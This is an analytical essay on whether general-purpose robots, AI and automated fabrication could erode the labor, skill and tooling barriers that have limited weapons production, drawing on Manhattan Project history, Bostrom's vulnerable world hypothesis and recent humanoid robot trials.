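# Robots, universal fabrication and the physical barriers to making dangerous things

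## What stands between a weapon design and a finished weapon

A production barrier is anything physical or practical that stops someone who has a design from making the object. For some weapons, the barrier has held for decades after the knowledge spread. Physicists in several countries understood the main ideas behind the atomic bomb before anyone had built one. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), and as far as anyone knows, no group outside a government has ever had one. Treaties explain part of this, and the difficulty of making a bomb explains much of the rest.

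Engineers are working on machines that could lower the barrier. A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks without being re-engineered for each one. Universal fabrication is the ideal of one machine, or set of machines, that can make almost any object from a data file and basic materials. 3D printing, which builds objects layer by layer from a digital file, is a partial step towards it. Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed technology in which nanoscale machines would guide reactive molecules into place to build large objects from data files. Nobody has built such a system.

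### The parts of the barrier

The production barrier has six parts, all of them familiar from ordinary manufacturing.

- The labor barrier is the need for enough people to do the physical work: a furniture firm with three carpenters and an order for ten thousand chairs will miss its deadline however good the drawings are.
- The skill barrier is the need for people who can do the work well, including what they know only from practice, as a new baker learns on following an old baker's recipe and getting a flat loaf.
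- The tooling barrier is the need for specialised machines, and for the machines that make those machines; a plastic bottle cap costs almost nothing, but only after someone has cut a precise steel mould for it.
- The materials barrier is the need for inputs of the right kind, purity and quantity: a steelworks without chromium cannot make stainless steel.
- The energy barrier is the need for enough power to run the process, which is why companies put aluminium smelters near cheap electricity.
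- Process time is how long a step takes whatever the number of hands, such as the months a cheddar spends ripening.

The baker's missing knowledge is tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody has fully written down and that people pass on through practice.

A maker can sometimes substitute one input for another, as a factory does when it buys a machine to replace ten workers. But if an input is missing and has no substitute, production stops, however plentiful the others are. So it matters how much of each input a given weapon requires.

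### Where the Manhattan Project's money and people went

The Manhattan Project, the American-led program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, had to produce fissile material and design a bomb around it. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and neither occurs naturally in a usable form. The project's financial records are detailed enough to compare the costs of the two tasks. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which draws on the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, lists the spending by site through the end of 1945.

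| Part of the project | Cost (millions of dollars at the time) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials (mostly raw uranium) | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
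| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

The Manhattan Project spent about 21 dollars on Oak Ridge and Hanford for every dollar it spent on Los Alamos, the design laboratory. A single enrichment plant at Oak Ridge cost nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein divides the total into about 73 percent for plant, which he takes to mean construction and other one-off costs, and 27 percent for operations. Most of the money bought a production system that had to exist before the first bomb could be built. Wellerstein considers the project arguably more a feat of industrial production than of scientific research.

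The staff divided in much the same way. Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to put peak employment at 125,310 in mid-1944, of whom a couple of thousand at most, or under 2 percent, were at Los Alamos. People also left constantly (a fifth of Hanford's construction workers in an average month), so he estimates that the project had to hire about half a million people by the end of the war. The construction camp at Hanford alone housed 50,000 people at its peak, according to the Department of Energy.

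Cost shares are a poor guide to which skills are hardest to obtain, though. The Manhattan District's official history of its personnel describes recruits ranging from common laborers to Nobel Prize winners, some much harder to find than others. When the District couldn't recruit enough electricians, it borrowed them from their employers for ninety days at a time. A federal commission forced other war contractors to give up machinists and toolmakers, despite the contractors' protests. The District also paid some scientists more than it thought justified because it could not succeed without them. None of these groups was a large part of the budget, but a lack of any one of them could have stopped the work.

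Energy and time are real but smaller constraints for a country as rich as the wartime United States. According to Wellerstein's essay *The Manhattan Project*, Oak Ridge used roughly 1 percent of the nation's electricity. The project's main effort took about three years, which is still faster than any other nuclear weapons program.

Some of this imbalance arose because the project's leaders were in a hurry and did not know which enrichment method would work, so they built very large plants for more than one. A later program with better information could spend less. Nuclear weapons are also an extreme case, because their key material is so hard to produce. For a weapon made from common materials, skill might be the main obstacle and materials a minor one.

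Two other wartime programs help distinguish the knowledge needed for a bomb from the work of producing one. In early 1942 the German army judged a bomb feasible but declined to commit to a major effort because of the expense, the risk and the time it would take. Wellerstein describes this as a decision about resources, not a failure to understand the physics. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project who sent home what the Americans had learned. By Bostrom's account, the Soviet program would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Even with the spies' help, the Soviets still had to build the factories, and their program took about 600,000 people, more than the American one, on the estimates that Wellerstein cites.

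Fissile material counts as a material, but it has been scarce mostly because of the labor, machinery and electricity needed to produce it. If robots supplied the labor and automated factories supplied the machinery, part of the materials barrier would fall too. One of the main disagreements between optimists and skeptics about automation is how large that part would be.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's paper contains the best-known thought experiment about what would happen if the barrier were not there. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have followed had it turned out that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. (Nobody can; the example is deliberately fictional.)

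In this version of history, Szilard sees at once that he must keep the discovery secret, but he can't. If he refuses to explain the danger, few colleagues will agree to stop publishing, and if he does explain it, he spreads the idea. If he persuades the US government to ban nuclear physics, students and professors shut out of the field will wonder why, some will work it out, and scientists abroad will find it independently. The government could try to ban the ingredients instead, but glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance, with severe penalties for owning forbidden materials. In his pessimistic ending, society breaks down into factions that fight each other with nuclear weapons.

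Bostrom assumes that in any large population a few people would choose mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it, a group he calls the "apocalyptic residual". Suppose this group were one person in ten million (an invented figure). If only ten thousand people in the world were able to build a city-destroying weapon, the expected number both able and willing would be one thousandth of a person. If the production barrier fell and all eight billion people could build one, the expected number would rise to 800 without any change in people's motives.

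Bostrom says a world has a "Type-1 vulnerability" if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, given today's limited policing and weak global governance, the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The less destructive a technology is, the easier it must be to use to create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people could build a bomb in a year, but it was bulky and had a fairly small yield, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive, though a well-funded terrorist organisation would become much more dangerous. If the same effort could produce a biological agent able to kill billions, he expects that civilization would probably last no more than a few years.

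The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In a reply to Bostrom, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend, whether with guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. That is a fair objection to a claimed trend, but a weaker one to Bostrom's paper, in which he leaves open whether a technology of this sort exists and considers what would follow if it did. Bostrom mostly imagines the danger arriving as a new discovery. It could also come from cheap automated production, if that let many people make a weapon that is already understood but that only states can make now. As long as production takes heavy industry, governments can monitor a limited number of plants and suppliers. Without that option, Bostrom's remedy is surveillance of nearly everyone.

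### The forecast and the reply

In the most ambitious version of the forecast, AI that can do the thinking of skilled people can also direct machines, so general-purpose robots take over physical work and labor no longer limits output. The AI supplies the know-how, and copying a trained system costs far less than training another machinist. Automated factories make the machine tools, the robots and the next factories. Finally, atomically precise manufacturing (APM) shrinks much of the factory to the size of a desk and uses common elements as raw material. A maker would then need little more than a design, a power supply and feedstock (the raw material that a fabricating machine takes in).

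Its main proponents emphasize different steps. Eric Drexler, the engineer who set out the path to APM in 1981, argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AI has removed a long-standing obstacle by making proteins much easier to design. He also grants that the remaining chain of developments is long, and that advances in robotics and production capacity have broadly similar implications. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues more broadly in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that as AI replaces human guidance and robots replace human hands, the main limit on industrial growth "melts away". Two of its researchers, Davidson and MacAskill, describe a sequence in *When will AI transform the physical world?* in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves, and then APM arrives.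 Damon Binder makes the fewest assumptions in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He supposes AI that can do human cognitive work and no other new technology, and still concludes that physical output could double about once a year and that a state could build an arsenal with no defense workers. As for small makers, the most worrying step is APM. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) judged that it would probably allow people to produce new weapons quickly, cheaply and in quantity from "an extremely small manufacturing base".

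Skeptics reply that hands, skills and machines were never the only barriers. Ore must still be mined, power stations take years to build, and adding robots does not speed up some processes. Chemical processes cannot turn one element into another, so a machine supplied only with carbon and silicon cannot make uranium. Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is possible even in principle. Britain's Royal Society had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature, the physicist Philip Moriarty thought the method would work only for a limited range of materials, and a US National Academy of Sciences review concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict its speed, error rates or range of products. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) still described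 the field as being at an early stage, with a literature full of older, speculative papers. Proponents accept some limits. Drexler says that APM does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object, and Binder expects cheap oil to run out and electricity supply to take about four years to double at first.

### Who is doing the making

How much these barriers matter depends on who is trying to build the weapon. A state has territory, a power grid, tax revenue and the legal authority to move people and materials where it wants them, as the Manhattan District did with toolmakers from other firms. An organised group, such as a company, a militia or a terrorist organisation, has money and members but lacks that authority, and if its purpose is illegal it also has to hide. An individual has only their own savings, spare time and labour.

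A large state can already make weapons, so removing the labor barrier mostly means it gets more of them, sooner. A small state gains more, because its population would no longer limit its industry. Binder expects that a country with few people and an automated industrial base could field far more firepower than a populous country without one. Removing the skill barrier saves a state years of training and failed attempts, but it can usually hire or train experts eventually.

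An organised group is more likely to be short of skill and tooling. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks both would probably have used them, so groups with real resources have had the motive. Robots would help such a group in a way they would not help a state, because every worker it does not need to recruit is one fewer person who might inform on it. A company at the front of the technology is a different case, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that one could build an automated military force from scratch.

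An individual lacks nearly everything needed to make a weapon, so removing one barrier usually leaves several others. A robot that welds perfectly is no use to someone who cannot get the metal. The exception is a weapon whose materials are common and whose equipment is cheap, where skill may be the only barrier. In that case, a machine that supplied the skill would let an individual finish the weapon, and individuals are by far the most numerous of the three.

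## Labor: robots that can do general physical work

Factories have used robots for more than sixty years and still need workers, because each robot could do only the job that engineers had set it up for. An engineer guides a classical industrial arm through a series of positions, or types them in, and a controller repeats them, sometimes thousands of times a day. The arm can't detect whether a part is there, so the factory has to deliver every part to the same spot at the same angle, usually with conveyors and clamps designed for that product. When the product changes, the owner has to pay for much of this setup again. Most robots still do narrow, repetitive jobs with advance programming or a remote operator, according to Google DeepMind (2026), which released a new control model for robots in July.

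### How a general-purpose robot works

The control software of a general-purpose robot is a neural network called a vision-language-action model. Suppose someone tells the robot to put a towel in a basket. The network takes the instruction, the latest camera images and the current position of each joint, and computes target positions for the hands, fingers and body. The motors move the robot a tiny distance towards those targets, then new images arrive and the network computes the next targets. Nobody has to specify in advance where the towel is, and if it slips, the network changes the targets once the next images show the towel's new position.

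The cycle has to run fast, but large networks are slow. One solution is to split the job between two networks, as Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, does in its control model *Helix*. The larger network interprets the scene and the instruction and passes a compressed summary to the smaller one, which issues 200 sets of movement targets a second. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version, which adds another network to control the whole body and keep it balanced. That network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

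The most direct training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and matching movements. Training then adjusts the network until it responds to those images with nearly the same movements. The drawback is that each hour of data takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time.

Video of people is much cheaper, though it shows human hands instead of robot ones and contains no motor commands. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure reports that its robot learned to find its way through cluttered spaces from human video alone. The company now gathers recordings of human activity through a phone app and calls the collection Index. *Introducing Index* explains that Figure built this system after outside vendors could not supply enough data of the right quality and variety. *A new AI model for general-purpose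 humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute each week, and that the collection grows by about 35 minutes of activity every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day.

Robots can practice in simulation when practice on a real machine would be slow or destructive. A simulated robot can fall over a million times without breaking anything, so engineers rely heavily on simulation for walking and balance. Cloth and soft objects are harder to simulate accurately.

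Developers usually train a network first on a large, mixed set of examples (pretraining) and then on a smaller set showing the job they want it to do (fine-tuning). The Toyota Research Institute tested whether pretraining helps, using about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* contains the results of its blind, randomised trials, 1,800 on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation. Pretraining on many tasks made the robots more successful and more robust.

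### Thirty unfamiliar homes

A robot can do well in the room where it trained and fail in an unfamiliar house. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, in *π0.5* (2025), considered adapting to new places a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity. In September 2026 Figure tested its Figure 03 humanoid in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, as its chief executive Adcock (2026) announced. The robot's jobs were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed.

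*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026) describes strict rules for the test. Figure had fine-tuned its new model, Helix 2.5, on the three jobs in other places, but it collected no data in the 30 homes. It also checked that the test toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the fine-tuning data. Before each trial, staff scattered the toys and messed up the bed. The robot passed only if it finished the whole job, which for the living room meant putting all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial counted as a failure. Figure then repeated the trials with an otherwise identical network that had not been pretrained on Index.

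| Job | Without Index pretraining | With Index pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's own text puts the lower total at 9 percent, but its counts come to 8.3.)

Only the pretraining differed, so the gap between the columns is good evidence that recordings of people can teach a robot something it can use in a new place. It doesn't show that the robot can do household jobs in general, because the robot had practised all three jobs, and each used its own fine-tuned version of the network. Still, the three jobs made up very little of what it had learned from people, with none accounting for more than 1.9 percent of the Index data, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Helix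 2.5 also used half as much job-specific data as the previous model and matched the success rate that model had reached in the one place where it trained.

Figure found that performance rose steadily as it added Index data, and it has committed an initial $3.5 billion to computing, Fox reports. Some competitors say the model does not really generalise, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). A robot that fails at 44 percent of household chores needs someone nearby to finish them, and Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not a solved problem.

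### Pilots and promises

Factories had five million industrial robots in use in 2025, up 9 percent from 2024, and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that growth rate, the world's stock would double in about eight years. China accounted for 59 percent of the new installations, while installations in the European Union fell 11 percent, Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. These totals cover every kind of industrial robot, so they show how widespread the classical arm is but very little about the new machines.

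The numbers for humanoids on real production lines are much smaller. The best-documented case is BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where an earlier Figure robot placed sheet-metal parts for welding during a ten-month pilot in 2025. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that it placed more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, for more than 30,000 cars. That is about one part every 50 seconds and four hours of work per calendar day. BMW also had to add safety barriers and improve the factory's wireless coverage.

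Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives some results from similar trials in Chinese factories. Robots from Aitu, a sewing technology company, separate pieces of fabric successfully 97 percent of the time, for one product category and one type of cloth. At an electronics manufacturer, a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. On a seat-belt line, the same model cut the time for a hole-tapping job from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. Each of these results comes from a single job at a single station. Aitu's general manager says the robots still can't run a whole production flow without people, and he expects coordinated work across several tasks to begin scaling up between 2028 and 2030.

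Companies can already build humanoids faster than they can find work for them. Agibot, a Shanghai company, had produced 15,000 by June 2026 and expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 during the year, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The factory deployment its executives cited involved eight robots working on one tablet-computer line for six days. In September another Chinese manufacturer, UBTECH, opened a plant with an announced capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) notes that the planned pace of one robot every ten minutes is based on a simulation and a plant that has only just started operating, and that nobody knows how quickly real orders will fill that capacity.

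Some large orders for robots are conditional. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses over four years. But trials start only in 2027, and the rollout depends on the robots meeting agreed targets for safety and productivity, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). China's government aims to have the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, but meeting that target would not require 10,000 robots to be doing useful work.

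Agibot's experience suggests that this gap could close quickly. Its first workstation took about four months to get running, and copies took one or two weeks each. Once a robot does one job reliably, the number of robots doing that job can rise about as fast as factories can build and install them, because each new robot doesn't have to learn the job separately, as a human worker does.

### What lights-out factories leave to people

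Some factories already run with almost nobody inside. They are called "lights-out" factories because machines can work in the dark. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has run one since 2001 in which robots help build other robots. Press accounts from the 2000s reported that its longest unsupervised runs lasted 30 days. Many machine shops do this on a smaller scale, with staff loading metal blanks in the evening and collecting finished parts in the morning.

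These factories automate the repetitive steps of production, such as cutting, carrying, assembling in a fixed order and testing. People still design and program the line, bring in supplies, replace worn tools, clear jams and rebuild the line when the product changes. In 2012 the journalist John Markoff reported in *The New York Times* that a Philips plant in the Netherlands used 128 robot arms to assemble electric shavers. It still had several dozen workers on every shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in China. Companies can also automate too much. In 2018 Elon Musk admitted that Tesla's excessive automation had been a mistake, after the company tore out a complicated network of conveyors at its car factory.

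A weapons maker with a lights-out plant would therefore need few assembly workers, but it would still need engineers and technicians. It would also need a reason to make thousands of identical objects, because a fixed line rarely pays for itself otherwise. The remaining jobs are mostly irregular, such as clearing jams that differ each time. General-purpose robots are the first machines with a realistic chance of doing these jobs, although Le Fil Robotique reports that no humanoid yet moves on its own among dozens of different workstations.

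### Two hundred steps in a row

Long jobs are hard to automate because small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose a product takes 200 steps, each step works 99 percent of the time, and failures are independent. The chance that all 200 steps succeed is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. If each step works 99.9 percent of the time, the chance is about 82 percent. To complete the whole sequence 99 percent of the time, a robot could fail only about one step in 20,000.

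The same arithmetic, run in reverse, gives an estimate of the success rate per toy in the 30 homes. Helix 2.5 put away every toy in 40 percent of trials. If each of 14 toys was an independent step, it succeeded with each toy about 94 percent of the time. The version without pretraining put away every toy in 5 percent of trials, which implies about 81 percent per toy. A fairly modest gain per toy therefore produced an eightfold gain on the whole job, and a few more percentage points per toy would bring another large jump. This is encouraging for people who expect fast progress, but 94 percent is still very far below what a 200-step process needs.

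Demonstration videos are a poor guide to reliability for the same reason. Figure showed a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions without help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts. A robot with 99 percent reliability per action would complete all 61 about half the time. One with 95 percent reliability would do so about once in 23 attempts, which is still often enough to film a successful run.

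The G2's shift in the electronics factory is better evidence. It made no errors in 2,283 tasks, which means with 95 percent confidence that its true error rate was below about 0.13 percent. If a robot could do 200 different steps that well, the whole sequence would succeed at least 77 percent of the time. But the G2 was doing narrow factory work in a setting arranged for it, and it might not be as reliable at another job.

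Ordinary factories can tolerate imperfect steps because they check the work. At UBTECH's plant, automated stations fit more than 2,000 fasteners and record how tight each one is. Each finished robot then runs for over four hours before a visual inspection. Robots can also check and redo their own work. In one Helix 2.5 video, the robot missed the last object, changed its angle and tried again (智东西, *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law*, 2026).

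Retries make a robot much more likely to finish a long process. If the robot can repeat any failed step once in the 200-step process at 99 percent per step, its chance of finishing rises from 13 percent to 98 percent, provided it notices every failure and the failures do no damage. If it notices only nine failures in ten, the chance is about 80 percent, and most of the remaining failures come from undetected mistakes. A factory with cheap materials doesn't need retries. At a 13 percent success rate, it can start seven or eight items for every good one it wants and throw the rest away.

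All of this assumes that the maker loses little when a step fails. If one bad step ruins a batch that took months or used up the only supply of a scarce material, the maker has to start again. If the only real test of a product destroys it, the maker can test a sample but can't check the items it means to keep. Some failures are also dangerous. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one failed step in a hundred causes a fire or a leak that ends the project. At 99 percent reliability per step, making one item in 200 steps carries a 2 percent risk of disaster, and making fifty carries a 63 percent risk, even if the maker can retry every other failed step.

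This gives some protection against small groups using unreliable robots for dangerous work. It protects less against a state, which can spread the work over several sites and continue if it loses one.

### Is touch the missing piece?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, doubts that today's training methods can make robots dexterous. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that human dexterity depends on touch, which video doesn't record, so collecting more video won't supply the missing data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors of the most sensitive types. When researchers numbed a volunteer's fingertips, the volunteer took several times as long to strike a match, despite still being able to see. Brooks adds that AI learned to handle speech and images from data that engineers already knew how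 to capture and prepare, after decades of work on microphones and cameras, and that nothing comparable exists for touch.

Binder thinks hardware is not the obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they could not see or think for themselves. His best evidence is that machines can do difficult physical work when a person controls them. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and later used remote machines to build structures underwater and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch, and robot hands are already better than that. Binder also points out that production requires dexterity mainly because people designed it around human hands, and that a factory could mount a tool directly on the arm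 instead of having a robot grip it.

Binder's examples show that crude hands are enough for a lot of skilled work. They are a less convincing reply to Brooks, because every operator in them had learned by touch, over a lifetime, how objects behave when pushed or squeezed. An AI trained only on video lacks that experience. It may manage without it, or it may need touch data during training even if it could later work with a simple gripper.

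The results so far partly support each of them. Helix 2.5 folded towels in unfamiliar homes after pretraining that relied on human recordings, which is more than Brooks's argument would suggest. But cloth was harder than toys. By the same backward calculation, the robot got each towel right about 89 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for each toy. It was also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in one video. Xinhua reports that walking and navigation are maturing while grasping, turning and assembling remain harder, and that a robot trained on one fabric may struggle with another. Robot makers evidently value touch, since the Figure 03's fingertip sensors detect a force of three grams. If Brooks is right, work with soft, slippery or fragile things will be automated late, and Binder's argument will hold earlier for jobs that a factory can redesign around a simple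 gripper.

### What a robot worker would cost

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks. The calculation is based on a robot that works all 168 hours of the week and replaces one worker at a time, at $30 an hour, which saves $5,040 a week. The purchase price is plausible, since Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and another company, 1X, advertises its home robot at $20,000.

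The assumption about working hours matters more. The robot has to do 1,000 hours of human work to earn back its price. At the pace of BMW's pilot, that would take about eight months if the robot worked as fast as a person and cost nothing to run. Salvador points out that buyers also have to pay for maintenance, supervision and the time people spend correcting failures. Aitu expects its fabric-handling robot to pay for itself in about 18 months, though the prices and wages in that case differ from Binder's.

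Binder is describing robots run by an AI that can do any cognitive work a person can, so the comparison with present machines doesn't refute him, though it shows how far they have to go. Many factory owners would still accept an 18-month payback, particularly if they can't find workers. Aitu's manager says the clothing industry already has that problem. A secret weapons project might accept much worse terms, because its trouble hiring has little to do with wages.

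### A project without accomplices

Anyone who needs workers for something terrible has to find willing people and trust them. Each one might refuse, leave or go to the police. Suppose each person in a project has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it (an invented figure) and that they act independently. The chance that at least one reports it within a year is 63 percent with 100 people and 5 percent with five. If robots let five people do the work of 100, the project becomes much more likely to stay secret.

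History suggests that this check is real but unreliable. Historians usually name the physicist Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people and ran for well over a decade before a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and told British officials how large it was. Secrecy, fear and patriotism kept most people working, and many knew only their own part. A state that can imprison its workers' families has less to fear from them than a terrorist group or a company does. But a ruler whose people had begun to turn against him would also gain from replacing them with robots.

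Robots can also work where people can't work safely. A project that uses people around toxic, radioactive or explosive materials must either protect them, which takes money and knowledge, or accept that some will be hurt and need doctors, and that others will quit out of fear. If robots do the work, an accident destroys equipment instead of injuring workers. It could still contaminate the site or alert the neighbours, but it leaves fewer witnesses, and the people in charge can be more reckless.

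Today's robots don't offer this kind of privacy. The 1X home robot has only basic autonomy, and its owner can schedule a remote human expert to supervise unfamiliar jobs. Anyone who used that service for a crime would be letting a stranger watch. Factory robots need technicians to install and repair them, and the AI running a robot might refuse the job. As robots become more reliable, a project will depend less on outside helpers and will mainly need people who know how to do the work.

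## Skill: replacing hands-on know-how with AI and automated laboratories

A weapons maker can copy the parts of a skill that people have written down (explicit knowledge), but not the parts they haven't (tacit knowledge). MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that making a nuclear weapon depends on both. If they are right, the world could lose the ability to make one and so, in a limited sense, "uninvent" the bomb.

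### Uninventing the bomb

Tacit knowledge lasts only as long as there are people who have it, whereas textbooks of nuclear physics will survive short of a social catastrophe. If every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for two generations, the last experienced designers would die without having trained anyone. Engineers who later wanted to build a bomb would still have diagrams, and perhaps a few old weapons, but they would have to rediscover whatever the diagrams left out. MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why this should be easier than it was the first time.

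Their first evidence is the history of Los Alamos. Its founders expected a small laboratory because they thought producing the nuclear material was the hard part. The first plan provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries (MacKenzie 1996, in a reprint of the article in *Knowing Machines*). Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from taking on the purification of plutonium, but much of it came from engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be routine.

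The two researchers also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s these laboratories had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but the designers said that the programs left out some of the physics and that only an experienced person could tell which results to trust. One designer had tried and failed to write a classified textbook containing everything a designer needs to know. A newcomer with a good physics background took about five years to become useful, and the whole country had about fifty good designers. Manufacturing also required judgement. For each type of weapon, the factories sent the designers 150 to 200 reports a month about parts with nicks or scratches, and someone had to decide which flaws mattered.

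Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to say that their judgement was irreplaceable and that only tests could train it. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this problem and answer that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, which leave less room for error than crude ones.

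Then there is the record of countries and laboratories that tried to follow an earlier program.

| Program | What it started with | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A detailed description and diagram of the American bomb, from a spy | Four years to make a copy, slightly longer than the original took |
| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory | Five years, and a design that differed from the original |
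| Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory | Access to Los Alamos's documents | Its first two tests failed |
| Pakistan | A proven Chinese design, according to US officials | Several years to master part of it |
| Iraq | Foreign machines, published research and relevant software | No weapon after about fifteen years |

The leader of the Soviet bomb design team asked for 70 people, and officials wanted to know why so many. The team eventually needed many times that number. Livermore's first nuclear test was so weak that the tower holding the device stayed up.

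Most of these programs were producing their own fissile material at the same time, so the years in the table reflect industrial effort as well as skill. Livermore's figure doesn't have this problem because the lab could draw on the national stock, but it had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and untried designs fail more often. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which delayed that program by years. The other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the view that the skill is very hard to recreate.

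In a 1960s American experiment described by Nautilus, Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons and asked them to produce a credible weapon design from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they never had to build the weapon, and MacKenzie and Spinardi think building is the part that takes practice.

Mackenzie and Spinardi don't claim that uninvention would be complete. Everyone now knows that a nuclear weapon can work, which the first designers did not, and nuclear power stations would preserve some of the relevant skills. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they also accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Their evidence supports the fairly modest claim that the need for tacit knowledge made nuclear programs larger and slower than their planners expected,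 but it doesn't show by how much.

### A "show slower"

Later writers have mostly kept this modest version. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal in 2013, Dennis called a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a show stopper. A program without this knowledge fails more often in the early stages, spends more and takes longer, which gives other governments time to act.

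Dennis also notes that skills don't stay tacit forever. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Now laboratories buy a machine, and new users need only some training on it. Skills can also come from unexpected places. Many American physicists of the 1930s had built radios as a hobby, so they already knew how to solder and diagnose a faulty circuit when they joined the bomb project.

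Other scholars have looked beyond individual skill. The sociologists Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke studied how the American laboratories kept their judgements credible after explosive testing ended in 1992 and they had to rely on simulations and smaller experiments. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with dismantling its materials and institutions. On this view, a country that let its designers retire but kept everything else would have done little to uninvent nuclear weapons.

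Skill matters more for biological weapons, because most of the equipment has ordinary medical and industrial uses and is easier to get. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists about how they learned their work. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she describes a Soviet institute where leading virologists took about five years to acquire the skills specific to weapons, even with experienced people from another institute to teach them. Veterans of the American program, which started without such teachers, told her it took about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

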